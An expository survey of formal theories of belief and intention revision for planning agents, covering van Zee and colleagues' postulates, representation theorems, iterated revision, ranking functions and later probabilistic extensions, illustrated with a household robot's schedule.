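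The 2020 theorem also assigns to each intention database I a selection function γᵗI, which takes the models of the revised beliefs and the new intention and returns the intentions that the agent will have afterwards. A procedure that takes (ψ, I) and (φ, i) to (ψ′, I′) obeys all the postulates exactly when there are rankings and selection functions for which

Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ᵗψ) and I′ = γᵗI(Mod(ψ′), i).

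Van Zee and colleagues recover the ranking from the postulates by applying the revision procedure to pairs of models. For models m₁ and m₂, the formula form(m₁, m₂) is true exactly when the tree matches one of them up to t. They define m₁ as at least as plausible as m₂ if m₁ is a model of the old beliefs ψ or of the result of revising ψ by form(m₁, m₂).

R1 and R3 guarantee that at least one of the two trees remains, so the ranking can compare any two models. To prove the ranking transitive, the authors revise by a formula for three models and use R5 and R6 to relate the result to revisions by pairs. R2 puts the models of ψ at the bottom of the ranking, and R4 gives equivalent beliefs the same ranking. To find the selection function for a set of models, the authors write the formula for that set, apply ⊗ₜ to it and copy the resulting intentions.

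To derive the postulates from the construction, we start with given rankings and selection functions and consider the most plausible models of φ, which exist because there are finitely many trees up to t. By the fourth condition, if a model is among them, so is every other model with the same tree up to t. A single strong belief formula, ψ′, can therefore describe the whole set. R1 to R6 follow much as in Katsuno and Mendelzon's proof, and P1 to P5 follow from the conditions on the selection function.

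The proofs in both papers contain a slip about where to cut the trees. A path cut off at time t includes the states from 0 to t. The action at t leads from state t to state t+1, so the cut removes it, but the restricted language still includes statements about what the agent does at t. For example, suppose the bound is 0 and two trees have the same facts at the root, but Bobby can clean at time 0 only in the first tree. The trees are identical after the cut, so the fourth condition makes their models tie. But if Bobby believes that it can clean at time 0, a faithful assignment must rank the first tree as strictly more plausible, so no ranking can meet both requirements.

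The repair is to keep the action label at t and cut off only the state that follows. The formulas in the proofs already include the action at t, so the rest of the argument needs no change. The repair matters in ordinary cases such as Bobby's switch to cleaning equipment, which has a bound of 1 and an action at time 1.

### What the two halves of the theorem show

For beliefs, the theorem shows that a single ranking must determine all the revisions of a given belief state. This is not obvious from the postulates, because R1 to R6 only describe the results of revisions. The proof relies mainly on R5 and R6 because they connect what the agent believes after receiving different pieces of information.

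The half of the theorem about intentions shows much less. The selection function must meet five conditions, which are P1 to P5 with "the beliefs ψ" replaced by "the models of ψ". This half therefore restates the postulates in terms of models without revealing any structure behind them.

No postulate connects an agent's choices for different inputs. Suppose Bobby can no longer both go shopping and wash the car, and it keeps the intention to shop. If its database also contained an unrelated intention to water the plants, the postulates would allow it to keep the intention to wash the car instead. The original AGM paper also used selection functions, to choose among maximal sets of old beliefs. It proved that the postulates corresponding to R5 and R6 hold exactly when these choices follow a transitive preference. A comparable theorem for intentions would need new postulates.

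One postulate in the two 2016 papers linked different cases by requiring that agents with the same old intentions, the same new intention and equivalent revised beliefs end up with the same intentions. The 2020 article no longer lists this postulate, but its procedure guarantees it, because ⊗ₜ takes only the revised beliefs and the intentions as input, and the article represents each set of beliefs by one fixed formula. The requirement still doesn't connect choices made under different beliefs or with different sets of intentions.

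### Other accounts of intention revision

Van Zee and Doder found a circular definition in the proof of the representation theorem in the 2010 paper by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham. The proof maps a set of beliefs B to ρ(B), the set of paths on which B is true. In the paper's logic, whether a statement of necessity is true on a path depends on which other paths are in the set, so finding ρ(B) requires already knowing ρ(B).

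*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* gives an example in which the agent believes only □p₁ ∨ □¬p₁, meaning that it is already settled whether p will be true at time 1. The set of all paths on which p is true at time 1 fits this belief, and so does the set of all paths on which it is false. Combining the two sets doesn't work, because then it is no longer settled whether p will be true, so the definition doesn't pick out a single set. Van Zee and Doder left open whether a proof of the same kind could be repaired. The problem doesn't arise in PAL, because each model contains its own tree. Some models of the belief have a tree in which p is true at time 1 on every path, and the others have a tree in which it is false on every path.

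Other researchers covered a wider range of attitudes. Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge proposed in 2007 how to revise intentions together with beliefs, in a system that also represents desires and has a separate part for practical reasoning. In *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) set out a general framework for revising beliefs, desires and intentions, with AGM-style postulates that include a parsimony requirement similar to P5. They also compared strategies for reconsidering intentions. According to van Zee and colleagues, both works describe revision only at the level of formulas and do not prove a representation theorem like Katsuno and Mendelzon's, which would connect the postulates to rankings of models.

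In 2012, Steven Shapiro, Sebastian Sardina and colleagues studied which preferences should guide an agent when it revises conflicting intentions. They used hierarchical plans, in which a large task breaks down into smaller ones. The Luxembourg theory does not specify these preferences, so its selection function can follow any preference or none.

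## Revising repeatedly, and how the procedure goes wrong

A planner updates its databases repeatedly, but R1 to R6 put almost no constraint on how one revision affects the next. In the earlier table with two facts, Bobby believes that it has money and that the shop is open. Suppose it learns that the shop is closed, keeps its belief about the money, and then learns that the shop is open. Bobby should now return to its original beliefs, but R1 to R6 also allow it to conclude that it has no money. This is possible because the first revision produced a new belief formula, and a faithful assignment may give that formula any ranking with the formula's models at the bottom. Friedman and Halpern make the same criticism of AGM in *Belief Revision*, since AGM supplies no new ranking for the next revision.

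### Darwiche and Pearl's postulates

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed a remedy in 1997, which the Luxembourg group adopted. The agent revises an epistemic state Ψ, which contains its beliefs and anything else it needs for later revisions, such as a ranking. This weakens R4, which now requires equivalent results only when the whole epistemic states are identical, rather than whenever the beliefs are equivalent. Two robots may both believe that the shop is open, one after a single message and the other after five, and still revise their beliefs differently when they receive the same unexpected information.

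Darwiche and Pearl then added four postulates about an agent that first learns φ′ and later learns φ. Each corresponds to a condition on how the ranking changes when the agent learns something.

| | Beliefs after φ′ and then φ | Change in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If φ implies φ′, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only φ. | Models that fit the news keep their order among themselves. |
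| C2 | If φ contradicts φ′, the agent again ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only φ. | Models that don't fit the news keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If φ alone would have made the agent believe φ′, it believes φ′ at the end. | A model that fits the news and was more plausible than one that doesn't stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If φ alone would not have made the agent reject φ′, it does not reject φ′ at the end. | A model that fits the news and was at least as plausible as one that doesn't stays at least as plausible. |

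In the shop case, "open" contradicts "closed", so under C2 the first report does not affect Bobby's final beliefs, and Bobby still believes that it has money.

C2 can also make an agent forget too much. Suppose Bobby believes that the shop is closed and the stove is broken. Bobby then receives one message that the shop is open and the stove works, and a second that the shop is closed. Because the second message contradicts the first as a whole, C2 requires Bobby to believe again that the stove is broken, although nobody has withdrawn the news that it works. C2 does not force this result if the planner sends the two facts separately, so a planner should not join unrelated facts into one formula.

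### The iterated theorems

In their 2015 IJCAI paper, van Zee and colleagues proved two theorems about repeatedly revising beliefs up to a time bound t. The first is that the representation theorem for a single revision still holds when the agent revises epistemic states and R4 takes its weaker form. The second is that a procedure of this kind also satisfies C1 to C4 if and only if its rankings change in the way given in the right-hand column of the table.

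The proof for C1 shows how postulates about beliefs can constrain a whole plausibility ranking of models. For any two models that fit the news φ, there is a formula α that is true in just these two, up to time t. Since α implies φ, C1 requires that learning φ and then α gives the same beliefs as learning α alone. Those beliefs show which of the two models is more plausible, so learning φ cannot have changed the models' order.

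The 2020 theorem adds intentions by combining rankings that change in this way with the same selection functions as the theorem for a single revision. P1 to P5, the postulates for a single change of plans, therefore apply separately at each step, and no counterpart of C1 to C4 connects the steps.

### A procedure with numbers

The theorems describe a class of procedures without picking one. In the 2020 article, van Zee and colleagues also define a particular procedure, based on the ranking functions of the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A ranking function κ gives each model a whole number, with 0 for the most plausible models, and gives all models with the same tree up to t the same number. The agent believes whatever is true in every model at rank 0. If κ(φ) is the lowest rank of any model of φ, learning φ changes the ranks as follows:

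- κ′(m) = κ(m) − κ(φ) if φ is true in m
- κ′(m) = κ(m) + 1 if φ is false in m

The models of φ move down together until the best of them reach rank 0, and all other models move up by one. Each repetition of the same fact therefore pushes the models that contradict it one rank higher. But a single contrary report cancels any number of repetitions, because R1 always gives priority to the latest information.

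The procedure then rebuilds the intention database from scratch. If the new intention fits the revised beliefs, the procedure adds it. It then goes through the old intentions in order of time and keeps each one that is coherent with those already added. Van Zee and colleagues prove that the procedure satisfies every postulate, which also shows that the postulates do not contradict each other.

In their example, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, and believes that it can afford both. Then it learns that it cannot buy both. The lowest-ranked models that fit this news have rank 1, so all models that fit it move down one rank, and the models in which Bobby can buy both move up one. The last column of the table, which is not part of the original example, shows what happens if Bobby then learns that it can buy both after all.

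| What Bobby can buy | Rank at first | After "not both" | After "both after all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| either one, but not both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only one particular item | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| neither | 3 | 2 | 3 |

After the first piece of news, Bobby believes it can buy either item but not both. It has no new intention, so it considers the food first, keeps it, and then drops the equipment.

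The formula that van Zee and colleagues give for the second row does not match its description. It requires the precondition for buying equipment to hold at time 1 on every path, including paths where Bobby has just bought food. In PAL a true precondition makes an action possible, so Bobby could still buy both items. The formula should require the precondition to hold on at least one path. This correction does not change the ranks.

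### Intentions that do not come back

When Bobby learns that it can buy both items after all, every rank returns to its original value, but the intention to buy equipment does not return. P4 limits the agent to its current intentions and the new one, and the database has no record of what Bobby dropped. To restore the intention, the planner has to detect that it is gone and send it again.

The ranks recover fully only because of the numbers in this example. If the surprising models had started at rank 3 instead of 1, they would have ended at rank 1. The beliefs would still have returned, because C2 guarantees that. An agent that hears a false alarm and then a correction gets its beliefs back, but it may have lost part of its schedule.

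Considering the old intentions in order of time can also make the agent drop more of them than it needs to. Suppose Bobby intends to shovel snow at time 0, clean at time 1 and cook at time 2. It then learns that its battery will last for shovelling alone or for cleaning and cooking together, but not for shovelling and one of the others. Bobby considers shovelling first and keeps it, so it has to drop both other tasks. P5 allows this because it only forbids dropping an intention that the agent could have kept alongside those it keeps, and neither cleaning nor cooking fits alongside shovelling. Bobby would likewise drop ten later tasks if none of them fitted alongside shovelling, even if all ten could be done together.

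Van Zee and colleagues give no argument for preferring early intentions. One reason to prefer them is that a planner has more time to find a replacement for a later task. Another is that the procedure takes little computation. With 20 old intentions, it needs at most 21 coherence tests, while a search for the largest set that Bobby can keep might have to consider about a million sets. A procedure that made this search would also obey P1 to P5.

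The theory also doesn't keep track of the current time. The coherence test always checks what is possible as of time 0, however many revisions have taken place. Suppose Bobby has already spent its money on food, and the planner now requests equipment at time 1. As of time 0, Bobby could have saved the money for the equipment, so the procedure accepts the request and drops the intention to buy food, although Bobby has already bought it. To prevent this, the planner would have to report each completed action as a fact, in a form such as □₀do(food)₀. That formula means that buying food was the only thing Bobby could have done, which contradicts Bobby's earlier belief that it had a choice.

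### The bank robbery

Reviewers of the 2020 article pointed out a more disturbing result, in which Bobby comes to predict that it will rob a bank. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, and the planner requests that it buy equipment at time 2. It cannot afford both, but it could rob a bank at time 1. The coherence test allows any action at a time with no intended action, so it accepts the sequence of food, robbery and equipment, and P3 then requires Bobby to keep both intentions. Bobby's weak beliefs are what it believes on the assumption that it will carry out its intentions. If it believes that robbery is the only way to make both purchases, its weak beliefs include the prediction do(rob)₁.

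Bobby was not asked to rob a bank, and the robbery is not in the intention database, so time 1 still counts as free. If the planner schedules cooking at time 1, Bobby drops the equipment and no longer predicts the robbery. If the planner leaves time 1 free, it may assume in further plans that Bobby will have the stolen money, since the weak beliefs include the postconditions of everything Bobby expects to do.

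Van Zee and colleagues reply that an agent that wants to avoid robbery no matter what should include the formula □₀¬do(rob)ₗ among its strong beliefs for every time l up to the bound. They say Bobby will then reject the new intention to buy equipment.

This conflicts with their own postulates. Bobby has enough money for one of the two purchases, so buying equipment at time 2 is coherent on its own. P2 therefore requires Bobby to adopt that intention, and P1 requires Bobby to drop the intention to buy food. Bobby would refuse to buy the equipment only if it could not do so even without buying food. The added belief does prevent the robbery, but Bobby gives up the first errand rather than the second.

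A deeper problem with stating a prohibition as a belief is that Bobby must give it up on learning that robbery is feasible. As a strong belief, □₀¬do(rob)₁ means that Bobby cannot rob a bank at time 1, not that it must not. In PAL this implies that the precondition for robbery is false at time 1 on every path. If Bobby learns that the bank will be unguarded and that the precondition could be true, R1 requires it to accept this information and R3 requires its beliefs to stay consistent, so it has to drop the belief that was supposed to stop it. If the planner then asks for the food again, Bobby can accept it alongside the equipment, and it again predicts a robbery.

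Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge that revision can remove such a belief. They recommend leaving any action that the agent should never perform out of the set of available actions. New information can't undo this, because the language then has no formula about robbing. But this works only for actions that are always wrong. If a household robot may vacuum in the afternoon but not at night, its language has to include vacuuming.

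The coherence test could deal with such cases directly if it had a fixed list of forbidden actions and times, and filled free moments only with actions not on the list. Any plan that passed would have at least one permitted way of succeeding that Bobby's beliefs did not exclude, so its weak beliefs could never entail a robbery. Revision could not remove the list, because the list would not be a belief. Bobby would still drop the food in favour of the equipment, since that follows from P2.

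### Goals, persistence and probability

Van Zee and colleagues deliberately left out goals, but they regard them as central to revision because an agent that knew its goals could replace an intention instead of only dropping it. However, adding goals would move part of the planner's work into the databases, and van Zee and colleagues expect this to make the frame problem more pressing.

The frame problem is how to state briefly everything an action does not change. In the IJCAI paper, van Zee and colleagues give the example of a red table, which should still be red a moment later if nothing has happened to it. PAL has no axiom for this. If Bobby buys food at time 0, we can derive in PAL that there will be food at time 1, but not that the food will still be there at time 2. Someone has to enter that separately. Other logics of action, such as the event calculus, have detailed solutions, and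 van Zee and colleagues suggest combining them with their theory.

They also sketch how coherence could require a minimum probability. The number of different trees up to the time bound is finite, so an agent can assign a probability to each. The probability of Cohere(I) would then have to exceed a threshold. The threshold would apply to the whole schedule, which would make long schedules hard to keep. For example, if ten independent errands each have a 95 per cent chance of being feasible, the chance that all ten are feasible is only about 60 per cent.

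To get from probabilities back to beliefs, van Zee and colleagues borrow a rule from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, under which an agent believes a statement if its probability stays high whatever else the agent learns. Leitgeb considers only information compatible with the statement, but van Zee and colleagues omit this restriction. Their version therefore requires the probability to stay high even after the agent learns that the statement is false, so the agent could believe only what is certain. The representation theorem is only conjectured to hold in this setting.

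### Later work

The fullest extension so far is *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024), by Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, including Dastani and Doder from the same group. It treats actions with uncertain outcomes, which PAL cannot represent. It builds on a logic that Dastani, Doder, two of their 2024 co-authors and Brian Logan presented in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic for Reasoning about Bounded Policies* (2023). The logic's models are Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. A policy determines what the agent does in each situation. Beliefs and intentions are coherent if, in at least one model of the beliefs, some policy achieves the intentions with a probability above a threshold θ.

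Their example is Theo, who has five dollars and intends to go to a concert. A ticket and his favourite beer each cost five dollars. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90 per cent chance of attending. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that a free ticket arrives in the post. He now also wants to buy a beer tomorrow. The two intentions are coherent with θ = 0, because he might get the free ticket, but not with θ = 0.05, and Theo then has to give up the concert.

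This threshold differs from the one in the 2020 sketch, where the probability measured how confident the agent was that its plan was feasible. Motamed and colleagues require only that the odds be good enough in one model compatible with the agent's beliefs. If Theo had no belief about his chances at the ticket office, his intention to attend would pass at any θ below 1, because in some model he is certain to get a ticket. The agent therefore remains optimistic, as Shoham recommended, wherever it has no information about the odds.

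The 2024 paper makes more progress on the structure of intentions by allowing an intention to be any formula about a course of events, such as repeating an action until success is likely. The postulates for revising intentions mirror R1 to R6, and the representation theorem gives intentions their own ranking. If beliefs and old intentions are fixed, an agent's responses to different new intentions must all follow from one ranking, whereas P1 to P5 don't relate these responses to each other. However, the agent must adopt every new intention, even one its beliefs rule out. Motamed and colleagues plan to relax this requirement.

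Van der Torre and van Zee also describe procedures that a program can run. Each belief comes with a finite list of weaker and weaker versions. When the agent receives new information, it takes the first version compatible with that information and adds the information to it. The agent revises its intentions in the same way.

Intentions in this logic can be negative, so an agent could intend "do not rob a bank in the next ten steps", which cannot be expressed with pairs (a, t). This intention would have no special protection, so a later intention that required a robbery would override it. Motamed and colleagues leave repeated revision to future work.

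Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, who are outside the group, make a brief criticism in *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus* (2020) about what an agent should learn from a failure. They discuss a robot that fails to pick up a cup. It might conclude that this attempt failed, that it can never pick up this cup, or, after failing with another object too, that it cannot pick up slippery things. They remark that earlier work on revising beliefs about actions, including the 2015 IJCAI paper, has not usually addressed how to specify how general the conclusion should be. In PAL, whether a stove that fails at six will also fail at seven depends on the ranking, and the postulates give no reason to prefer either answer. In Klassen and colleagues' system, the person who writes the axioms controls how far the agent generalises, but has to anticipate the possible failures.
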